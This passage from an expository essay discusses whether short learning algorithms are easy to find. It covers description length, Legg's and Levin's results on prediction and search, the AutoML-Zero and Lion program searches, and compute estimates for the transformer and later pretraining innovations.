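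Post-training adds less code than one might expect. Developers first continue the same training on curated conversations. Then the model writes answers, which a person, another model or a program scores, and the model learns from the scores. In *Back to the future*, his slides on data-efficient language modelling, Hashimoto says that simple algorithms with the right data go quite far at this stage. Most of the added length is therefore in the conversations and the scores.

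Another of Karpathy's projects, *nanochat*, gives a better estimate of the length of a whole chat system. The programmer Simon Willison reports that it has around 8,000 lines, including a web interface, and relies on PyTorch, a large neural-network library. That is about forty times the length of microgpt, but an operating system has tens of millions of lines. About $100 of rented computing produces a model that can hold a simple conversation, and about $300 produces one slightly better than GPT-2.

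### Code, data and weights

When people call a language model simple, they may be referring to the length of its code, of its code and training data together, or of its trained weights. The table gives rough estimates of these lengths, uncompressed, for microgpt, the largest GPT-2 and a hypothetical modern model with 500 billion weights and ten trillion tokens of training text. (A token is the unit the tokenizer produces, in large models usually a word or part of one.)

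| | microgpt | Largest GPT-2 | Hypothetical modern model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10 kilobytes | 10 kilobytes, if the same code works with larger settings | 0.3 megabytes, if as long as nanochat |
| Training data | 0.2 megabytes | 18 gigabytes | 21 terabytes |
| Weights | 17 kilobytes | 6.4 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |

For the modern model, the data is about 70 million times as long as the code.

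Conditional description length makes the relation between the three exact. Write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y for free. If A is the training code, including the seed for its random numbers, D the data and W the weights, and if anyone who repeats the run gets the same result, then

K(W | D) ≤ length(A) + c.

Someone who already has the data needs only the code to reproduce the weights. Without the data, the limit is much weaker:

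K(W) ≤ length(A) + K(D) + c.

Karpathy's file fixes the random seed at 42, so its 200 lines and a list of names determine all 4,192 weights. By the same reasoning, someone who already has the ten trillion training tokens could describe a terabyte of weights with a few hundred kilobytes of code, plus the library it uses.

A trained model does not always need a long description. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, and the rules of Go fit on a page. In principle, the code, the rules and the random seeds are therefore a short description of its weights, with no data supplied. Nobody knows of a comparably short program that generates human text, which records what billions of people have noticed, worked out and argued about.

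The transformer's learning algorithm is short only if we don't count the trillions of tokens of human writing it learns from. Its shortness is still a real result because the same code works on whatever data it receives, though the data determines what the model learns to do. Karpathy suggests replacing the names his model trains on with cities, Pokémon or short poems, which the model will then learn to produce with no other change to the code.

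### How much of the recent progress is in the data

If the code has stayed short while the models have improved, part of the improvement may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They measured each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the newer recipe or data reduces the training compute needed to match the older one's score.

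At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0 times over the period and better recipes gave 3.7 times. The newest recipe on the newest data improved on the oldest pair by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give. The separate figures are therefore more useful for ranking the two sources of progress than for dividing the total between them.

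The scale is a bigger problem, because a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is a millionth of the 10²⁵ that a large training run can take. Patel and Han say that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think newer recipes mainly helped by making very large runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot detect. Even at this size, their version of GPT-3's recipe became unstable on one dataset. One reader objected that they should have compared how well the models predict text, the usual measure. They had ruled out measuring this on one fixed dataset because each model had trained on different text, but their choice of tests does affect the result. Training on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on the 2019 data, probably because the tests consist of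 ordinary English prose.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, with similar gaps. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on choosing training text, produced a model that roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 language tasks with 6.6 times less training compute. The paper credits the design of the dataset, although the two models may differ in other ways too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most progress in software may be due to data quality, but warns that existing estimates of total software progress are very uncertain. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates the gain from one category of algorithmic work, which excludes data, handling longer texts and fitting the software to particular hardware. He thinks this work has probably made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, not counting the transformer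 itself with well-chosen hyperparameters. A tenfold gain would be about 30% a year, not far from the 24% a year that Patel and Han measured for recipes.

The 2025 essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* acknowledges that algorithms have recently begun to matter more, citing new forms of attention, the optimizer Muon, which has begun to replace AdamW, and reinforcement learning, which now works well on language models. But it attributes the gains from reinforcement learning partly to data, because the method needs a model that already succeeds often enough to earn some reward.

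Better data does not always need a longer description. The 2019 collection consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted enough, with duplicates and poor pages removed. That rule fits in a sentence, and it works because many people had already judged which pages were worth reading. By 2025, developers were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same public copy of the web, so the description of each one, conditional on having that copy, may need little more than its filtering code and a classifier. The description becomes much longer when developers pay experts to write new material, because no rule for selecting web pages can produce that.

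### Legg's limit on short predictors

The measurements so far concern one algorithm, but a theorem by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a limit on every possible one. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method that learns to predict any sequence a computer can generate. The method has a short definition, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a short method that computers can run might come close.

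He considered infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far and always halts with a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. Legg proved that a predictor p able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself satisfy

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n.

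The proof builds a sequence that p gets wrong at every step. Each symbol is the opposite of p's guess from the symbols before it, starting with the empty string. If p always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111…, and if p first guesses 0 and then repeats the last symbol, the sequence is 1010…. A program can generate the sequence with a copy of p and a fixed number of extra instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If n were at least that large, p would have to learn the sequence, which contradicts p being wrong at every step. The proof also covers predictors that give probabilities, since the program can write whichever symbol p gives the lower probability.

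The limit is nearly tight, because Legg also constructed a predictor of about n bits that learns to predict every sequence a program of up to n bits can produce. It runs all of those programs and uses one whose output agrees with the symbols so far. To know how long to wait, it must contain a count of the programs that never stop producing output, which takes about n bits. The predictor is long because it contains this count, and its method of learning is short.

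The theorem implies that a program only slightly longer than the microgpt file generates a sequence that microgpt's learning algorithm never learns, however much of the sequence it trains on. Legg concluded that no elegant computable theory of prediction is extremely general, which rules out a short program that learns every sequence a computer can generate.

AGI as defined earlier needs much less than that. The sequence in the proof is constructed to defeat one particular predictor, and nothing suggests that language, science or engineering consists of such sequences. If a computer could simulate a human brain, the same proof would give a sequence that the person never learns to predict, yet people are generally intelligent. Short predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that looks for repetition will learn any repeating string, even if the repeated part is a billion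 random digits long.

Legg proved that one short predictor, of fixed length, learns every sequence for which some program can produce the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts with the first one whose output matches those symbols. It is a short and very general learner, but it is too slow to use. After 100 symbols, its next guess could take about 2²⁰² ≈ 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, and a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 10²⁵ times the age of the universe.

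## Why a short program can be hard to find

Legg's short predictor is slow because it runs every program up to a certain length until one fits. Someone who knew only that the algorithm for general intelligence was short could search for it in the same way. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, and a search that starts with the shortest would find an n-bit program in fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ trials. The program's length implies only this upper limit on the work needed to find it.

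A program's length limits the number of candidates to search, but at realistic lengths that limit is too large to be useful. A 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, less than most sentences, yet there are 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Programs are usually longer than keys. Carlini's program for running GPT-2 has 3,000 bytes, or 24,000 bits, and there are about 10⁷²²⁵ strings of that length. Most of these are not valid programs, and a computer could reject them at once. But even if only one string in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were valid, 10⁶²²⁵ would remain.

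A short program can also be easy to find, because many programs may do the same job. If a fraction ρ of the candidates works, random guessing takes about 1/ρ trials on average. One n-bit solution guarantees only that ρ is at least 2⁻ⁿ, and ρ may be far larger. A student can write a thousand-bit sorting program in a few minutes, because there are many ways to sort a list and the student knows some of them.

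### Levin's universal search

Blind search has another difficulty, which is that some programs run forever and no general test can identify them all in advance. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, stated a theorem that gets around this for any problem whose solutions are quick to check. One fixed procedure solves such a problem in the time that the fastest program for it needs, multiplied by a constant, plus a small allowance. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, writes the procedure as a loop:

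1. Set a budget T of one step.
2. Run each program p for fewer than T × 2^−l(p) steps, where l(p) is its length in bits, and check its output. The checking counts towards the steps.
3. If no output is a solution, double T and go back to step 2.

When T reaches 2²⁰, about a million, a 5-bit program gets up to 32,768 steps and a 15-bit program gets up to 32. A program that never halts uses up its share of the steps.

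The budgets limit the total running time. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares 2^−l(p) add up to at most 1, so each pass takes at most T steps. A program of length l that solves the problem in t steps gets enough time as soon as T exceeds 2ˡ × t. Since T doubles with each pass, it is at most 2 × 2ˡ × t in that pass, and all the earlier passes together take fewer steps than the last one. The total is therefore at most 4 × 2ˡ × t. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the limit as 2ˡ × t for a version that runs all the programs in parallel.

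This limit on the search time doubles with each extra bit of program length and with each doubling of the program's running time. The search finds a program that is ten bits longer than another but a thousand times faster at about the same point. If a program needs a thousand steps and the machine does 10¹⁸ steps a second, the limit is 19 minutes for a program of 60 bits and 40 million years for one of 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters. Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark on such constants that "Only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite", and 500 bits is about one line of code.

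Levin's procedure is optimal in the sense that the factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem grows. This matters to theorists comparing methods on larger and larger problems. It doesn't help someone who wants to discover one algorithm once, because that factor accounts for nearly all the computation they need.

Hutter reduced the factor to 5. His algorithm searches through proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time, and then runs the fastest one it has found. But the algorithm has a fixed overhead that grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. It also needs a formal specification of the problem, and Hutter writes that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all". Nobody has a specification of general intelligence precise enough for such a proof.

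### Prior knowledge, near misses and reused parts

Researchers know a lot about which programs are worth trying, and Levin's procedure can take this into account. In Schmidhuber's version, the searcher can replace the share 2^−l(p) with any probability P(p), and the search then takes time roughly t ÷ P(p). The program's length matters only through its effect on P. If an expert gives the right program a probability of one in a million, the search takes about a million times as long as running the program, whether it has 50 bits or 50,000.

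*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) uses the same idea for problems solved by making one choice after another. The search is guided by a policy, a rule that gives each choice a probability. It examines at most d ÷ π positions, where d is the number of choices on the way to the solution and π is the probability the policy gives to that whole path. Suppose the solution takes a hundred choices with two options each. Without guidance, the search may have to examine around 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ positions. If the policy gives the right option a probability of 0.9 each time, the limit is 100 ÷ 0.9¹⁰⁰, or fewer than four million. But a policy that favours the wrong options makes the search take longer to reach the solution. Sutton's history of AI suggests that something like this happened to researchers, whose knowledge of chess or speech led them away from simple general methods.

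Feedback on partial success also shortens a search. A real lock with a 256-bit key gives no such feedback, so a guess with 255 bits right fails in the same way as one with 128 right.

| Feedback after each guess | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole key is right | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |
| Which of the four 64-bit blocks are right | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Which of the eight 32-bit blocks are right | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
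| How many of the 256 bits are right | 257 |

In the last row, the guesser changes one bit at a time and keeps each change that raises the count. The key is the same length in every row, but finding it ranges from a few minutes' work to impossible.

Engineers can also reuse parts of earlier solutions. Schmidhuber gave his search program sixty tasks on an ordinary personal computer. In the first thirty, it learned to write strings of k ones followed by k twos. In the rest, it had to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. It spent half of its search time extending its latest successful program and half starting afresh. After a few days it had a general solution that worked for thirty disks, which takes more than a billion moves. Reusing the earlier solution made the search about a thousand times faster. Since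 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000, this reduced the search time as much as shortening the target program by ten bits would have.

Intermediate goals have a similar effect. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) describes a tree search that in effect starts a new search from every position it reaches, and cites a proof that the limit on how many positions it searches can be exponentially lower than for the ordinary version. On a path of a hundred two-way choices, someone who can recognise the right position after every tenth choice needs ten searches of about a thousand positions each, instead of one search of about 10³⁰.

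How hard an algorithm is to find depends mostly on how much researchers can learn from a wrong attempt, and they can't predict that from the algorithm's length. With language models, researchers do get graded feedback, because the error is a number and a slightly better step size usually makes it slightly smaller. This helps them improve a design they already have. It may do little to help them find a new one, since half of a new learning algorithm may do no better than chance, and even a complete one may at first do worse than an old method that has been tuned for years.

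### What it costs to recognise the right program

Computers can check a key in a tiny fraction of a second. A learning algorithm has to train a model before anyone can see whether it works, so the product that applied to Turing's child machines applies again:

search cost ≈ N × c,

where N is the number of candidates tried and c, the cost of testing one, takes the place of the effort of teaching. Hutter makes the same point about Levin's procedure, which takes at least as long as the number of checks multiplied by the time for each. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $22 million at the prices used earlier, so a thousand tests of that size would cost $22 billion, even if every candidate fitted on a page.

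In practice researchers run small tests first and give large ones only to the survivors. If m candidates survive, and q is the chance that the small tests let the right one through, then

search cost ≈ (N × c_small + m × c_large) ÷ q,

provided that a fresh attempt has the same chance as the last. Take 25,000 candidates, a small test of 20 minutes on one chip and a full test 10,000 times as large. The small tests take about 350 chip-days and full tests of ten finalists take about 1,400, while full tests of all the candidates would take 3.5 million. The saving is enormous as long as the small tests rank the candidates correctly. For an idea whose advantage appears only in large runs, q is close to zero, and more small tests do not help.

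### AutoML-Zero and Lion

Two teams at Google published measurements of their searches for short learning programs. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to find a whole learning algorithm from scratch. Each candidate had three functions, which set up the memory, made predictions and learned from the errors. Each line applied one of 65 operations from school mathematics, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The team left out derivatives, so the search had to build any method for adjusting weights in the direction that reduces error from the other operations.

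They first measured how rare good programs were. The easiest task was to fit a straight-line relationship, which they simplified further by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the number of lines. Even so, only about one random program in 10⁷ beat the standard method. For some other trivial tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10¹². They then tried evolution, which repeatedly picks a few programs at random from a population, copies the best with a small change and discards the oldest program. Evolution was about five times as efficient as random guessing on the straight-line task. On harder data, random guessing found nothing, while evolution produced a program that has 14 lines when cleaned up and trains a small neural network by backpropagation, the same backward calculation of derivatives that microgpt uses.

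In the main experiment, evolution started from empty programs and could use nearly all the operations. Each run used 10,000 processes for five days, or 50,000 days of work for one processor core. To keep c small, the researchers tested programs on tiny images compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers, and a core could test thousands of candidates a second. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of image classes that the search had not used. On full-size images, the best program classified 84.1% correctly, against 82.2% for the hand-designed network.

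Random guessing did so much worse because it cannot build on a partial success. Evolution found a series of improvements, each of which kept a program in the population long enough for the next. More computing also helped. In a simplified version of the experiment, no runs beat a plain network with 10 processes, but 10% did with 100 and 53% did with 1,000. However, the methods that evolution found were already known to researchers, such as averaging the weights over the course of training. The search space could not express some techniques that modern systems depend on, including the convolutions used in image recognition.

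Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for something much smaller, a replacement for the optimizer alone. They gave the search a great deal of help. The derivatives came free, and every program in the first population was a copy of AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer in general use. They estimated the number of possible programs as

n_f^l × n_v^(n_a × l),

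for l lines, n_f functions, n_v variables and n_a inputs per line. With their 45 functions, and supposing eight variables and two inputs per line, there are about 6 × 10²⁰ programs of only six lines. They tested two million random ones on a cheap task, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW.

Evolution did better, testing about 20,000 to 30,000 programs per run. Each test took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. The target tasks were more than 10,000 times as large as the tests, so the same search at full size would have taken at least 30 million chip-days.

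The small tests were an imperfect guide. As a run went on, its programs kept improving on the small tasks, but at some point they began to do worse on a task about 500 times as large. In half of 50 runs this happened early. Chen and colleagues therefore put the promising programs through a series of larger and larger tasks. They also simplified the winner by hand, removing an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and several other operations that made no difference. Six lines remained, which they named Lion. Its rule is

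w ← w − η × (sign(m) + λ × w),

where m is a running average of the derivatives mixed with the latest one, η is again the step size and λ is a small number that pulls the weights towards zero. Adam moves some weights further than others, but the sign in Lion's rule moves them all by the same amount, apart from that pull.

Lion cut the computing needed to train some image models by a factor of up to five and was adopted in Google's advertising system. Language models trained with Lion on a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a relative of Adam, but did slightly better on a set of language tasks. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) says that the abrupt sign function can keep some models from settling on a good solution, and describes a smoother version.

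Lion was a real discovery, but it closely resembles earlier hand-designed optimizers, which had used the sign of the derivative since at least 1993. The search that found Lion succeeded because it started near the answer, and it still took thousands of chip-days to find the six-line program.

### Program searches since Lion

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls this kind of search inefficient, noting that one Lion run had to test 30,000 programs despite its head start. The paper left the method out of its experiments, partly because each test in reinforcement learning usually needs a simulation that takes a lot of compute. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) searched a much smaller space, allowing only weighted combinations of a few standard operations. Its best optimizer beat Adam on image benchmarks and again relied on signs. This is only modest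 evidence that signs help, because the people who chose the operations knew the earlier optimizers.

Most recent searches use a language model to propose the changes. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs, has a language model modify them, scores the results and builds on the best. The paper applies the same approach to the mathematical problem of filling a grid with as many ones as possible without creating a certain forbidden pattern. The language model supplies the prior, since it mostly proposes sensible code and so wastes few trials on nonsense. *AdaEvolve* (2026) also uses near misses. It uses the size of recent improvements to judge how the search is going, and can propose a new overall tactic where an ordinary search would keep editing the same code.

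Even with this help, the searches often fail. FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, won attention for a result on the cap set problem, which asks how many points a grid in many dimensions can hold without three of them in a line. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of its 140 runs found that result, or one in 35. Repeating a run 35 times is practical when a computer can score each program quickly, as it can for points in a grid, but it would be much harder if each score required a large training run. Somebody also had to pay to train the language model that supplied the knowledge.

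### Whether shortness helps anyway

A short program can be hard to find even for a searcher who tries simple programs first. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* describes a formal version of this preference for simplicity, Solomonoff's method, which gives each program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so that short programs count for more while no computable hypothesis gets a weight of zero. Under this rule, a program that is 100 bits shorter than its rival is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. That is a strong reason to prefer the shorter program once both have been found, but it does not make either one easy to find. A 600-byte program, the size of the transformer part of Carlini's code, still has a weight of only 2⁻⁴⁸⁰⁰.

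The reply is right that a shorter program is easier to find if everything else is equal, but it seldom is. In the last row of the table of keys, a 512-bit key takes twice as many guesses as a 256-bit one, and a learning algorithm with fewer parts gives researchers fewer things to get right. But a competent team can write a payroll system of a hundred thousand lines on schedule, because each part has a clear purpose and the team can test it separately, while nobody could have scheduled the discovery of Lion's six lines.

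When choosing among programs, Chen and colleagues also favored shorter ones, on the intuition that simpler programs would work on a wider range of tasks. This let them get more out of their large tests, but it helps only after the search has produced some good candidates.

Only training runs can show whether Lion beats Adam, even though a competent programmer can read Lion's rule and add it to a training loop within an hour. Short programs are easier to understand, but this mostly helps rivals who copy an algorithm after someone else has paid for the tests, so shortness would also make a lead harder to keep.

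## How the transformer and its improvements were found

A team at Google built the transformer by combining parts that other researchers had published with a few of its own, and tested the result on a handful of graphics chips. The team did not use a program search like the one that produced Lion. Whether the transformer took few resources to find depends mostly on how much of the earlier research is counted.

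### From recurrence to attention

Before 2017, the leading translation and language models were recurrent neural networks, which read a text one symbol at a time. At each step the network combines the current symbol with a list of numbers, the hidden state, carried over from the step before. Everything it keeps from earlier text must fit in that list, so it tends to lose what came much earlier. The LSTM, introduced in 1997, keeps information for longer because it learns what to store and what to discard.

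In 2014, researchers working on translation added attention to a recurrent network. This let the network take a weighted average of its states for every word, instead of compressing the whole sentence into one list of numbers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the next step as the simple question of whether the model still needed the recurrent network. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed it and kept the attention. They also did without convolutions, which calculate each position from a small window of neighbours.

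Without recurrence, the model suited graphics chips much better, because these chips do many calculations at once. A recurrent network has to finish one step before it starts the next, so a text of a thousand symbols takes a thousand steps in sequence however many chips are available. Attention handles all the positions together. But it compares every pair of positions, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. One layer takes roughly n² × d operations with attention and n × d² with recurrence, where n is the number of symbols and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each one. For a sentence of 50 symbols and the paper's d of 512, attention takes about 1.3 million operations and recurrence about 13 million. Above 512 symbols, attention takes more operations than recurrence, but many of them can still run at the same time.

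Much of the rest was already available. The team reused the Adam optimizer, the practice of adding each step's input to its output, a way of normalizing the numbers between layers, and attention scores based on the product of a query and a key. Its own additions were small, such as running several attention heads side by side and dividing each score by √d, where d is the length of the query. If a query and a key are each lists of 64 random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their product has a typical size of √64 = 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push softmax to a point where the derivatives almost vanish and learning stalls. When the lists were long, an older and slower form of attention did better than the product scores without the division.

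Other choices made almost no difference. The team marked each symbol's position with fixed waves of different frequencies, but got nearly identical results when the model learned the position markers instead. Nobody could have told from the design alone which of these details mattered.

### A cheap paper with a long history

The team trained its models on one machine with eight P100 graphics chips. The standard model took 12 hours and the large one three and a half days. In English-to-German translation, the standard model scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, which combined several models, scored 26.36 and took 23 times as much training compute. In English-to-French translation, the standard model scored lower than earlier systems, but the large one beat them.

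Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated that all the training reported in the transformer paper, including the tests of variants, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, these experiments would now take about 45 chip-hours and cost about $90.

That is strong evidence that a short and very valuable algorithm can be cheap to find, but the $90 covers only the published experiments. According to the author note, Niki Parmar designed and tuned "countless model variants", and two other authors built a new codebase that massively sped up the research. The paper does not report how much compute the dropped variants used.

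The figure also leaves out everything the team inherited. Other groups had already tried to avoid calculating one step at a time, using convolutional models such as ByteNet and ConvS2S. Attention had been in use for three years before anyone built a leading translation system almost entirely from it. The hardware was also new. In 1997, when the LSTM was published, the fastest supercomputer in the world did about 10¹² operations a second and would have needed more than a year to run the experiments in the 2017 paper.

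Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. The last step can cost very little for a team that starts with many published parts. We can infer little from the $90 about the cost of finding an algorithm whose parts nobody has published yet.

### Thirty-six innovations and their compute

Barnett's estimate for the transformer is part of a larger study. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors, rather than picking the most cited ones. For each he went back to the original paper, calculated the FLOP used for every model it described, and noted the speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. The table shows some of his figures. The costs use the same rental price as before, so they reflect today's prices, not what the researchers paid.

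| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Cost at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $40 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $90 |
| Rotary position markers | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $220 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | $240,000 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $4,300 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $870,000 |

Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of computing. Most of these split a training run across many chips or reorganize the same arithmetic to run faster. The result is mathematically identical, so the researchers did not need to train a model to see whether it had improved, though they still needed the chips. One paper on training across large clusters ran a few short tests on hardware with a combined speed of 479,232 TFLOP/s, or about 1,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

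Among the other 27, the FLOP per innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.1. Computing per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation that uses significant computing will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2 million at the same price.

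This growth may mean that good ideas have become harder to find. It may also mean that researchers run bigger experiments because they have bigger machines. Barnett thinks this is at least part of the explanation, since the FLOP used to develop an innovation rises with the hardware its developers had. Researchers with less computing would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

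Barnett then found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if regulators had limited each project to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to the speed of eight H100 chips. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

His half includes many of the older ideas that needed less compute. GPT-2's training took an estimated 2 × 10²¹ FLOP or so. By the figures in his table, 21 of the 36 innovations fall within that cap, including the nine with negligible FLOP. None of the eight innovations dated 2024 do, although one misses narrowly.

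Barnett acknowledges that his figures cover only experiments reported in the final papers, so they leave out failed and preliminary runs. They count the paper that introduced an idea, but not the earlier research it built on or the later work showing that it still helped at large scale. They also leave out discoveries that closed laboratories kept to themselves. He calls his totals lower bounds on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because they could have used it more efficiently.

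In terms of the earlier formula for search cost, Barnett measured roughly the cost of testing the ideas that worked, but not the cost of testing those that failed. If only one idea in fifty works and all cost the same to test, the full cost is fifty times his figure. The transformer would still have been cheap, at $4,500, but multi-token prediction would have cost more than $43 million.

### Gains that grow with scale

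Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain one innovation at a time.

They began with ablations, experiments that swap a single component of a model for an older one and measure how much worse the model performs. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million weights and recorded the compute each variant needed to reach the same error on unseen text. AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as a plainer optimizer. Rotary position markers improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, a newer function in the feed-forward step by 1.17, and normalizing the numbers before each step instead of after it by 1.87. Different schedules for changing the step size during training made less than 5% difference.

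Together, the improvements gave a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four of its components in their older forms. Multiplying the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33. One possible reason is that modern components suit each other, so an old one does more harm in a modern model than it did in the model it came from. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

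So at small scale they could explain less than a factor of ten out of 22,000, and less than a hundred after allowing for data and other changes they had not tested. They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and compared the scaling laws. Each had the form

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows, so the transformer's lead widens. Setting the two losses equal shows how fast:

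gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093) ≈ C^0.28,

where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in that compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3, a weak standard | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4, a stricter standard | 29 |
| Typical compute of 2017 | about 77 |
| Typical compute of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352, by extrapolation |

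The modern and retro transformers had nearly the same exponent, which suggests that the newer components bring a roughly constant gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found one other large change whose value grows with compute, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any increase in compute into a bigger model. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. Later work traced the error in OpenAI's rule partly to the small size of the models it was based on.

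If the Chinchilla rule is right, a small test could have revealed little of its advantage over the rule it corrected. By the paper's formula, the two rules perform almost equally at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the Chinchilla rule is 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and more than 30 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The corrected rule is one line of arithmetic, but according to Barnett's table, the experiments behind it took about 2,600 times the compute of the transformer paper.

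Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM by 2023. The switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude. Much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore be a very small number of discoveries that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. A series of ever-larger transformers improves by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

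These totals rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight older chips. The fits end more than four orders of magnitude below the compute of 2023, so small errors in the exponents greatly change the totals. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves still meeting the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total of 3,360 could be from 485 to about 35,900. A less careful way of varying the gap gives a range from 17 to more than two million. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which draws on an earlier version of the paper, gives 91 instead of 77 for the transformer's gain in 2017.

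The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to tune large transformers and few studied how to tune large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that dropping one standard setting from the older LSTM recipe cut its loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They concede that undiscovered settings could narrow the gap or change the exponents. Forethought, however, thinks Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the role of scale, because they gave a constant factor of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each symbol. Other studies estimate gains of 7 or 20 that grow with compute.

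### Why small tests can reject a good algorithm

The transformer's advantage was easy to see in small tests, where it was a factor of 7.9. The fitted curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, far less than any serious experiment uses. Someone who compared the two designs with little compute would have picked the transformer, but would not have known that its lead would later grow to a factor in the hundreds.

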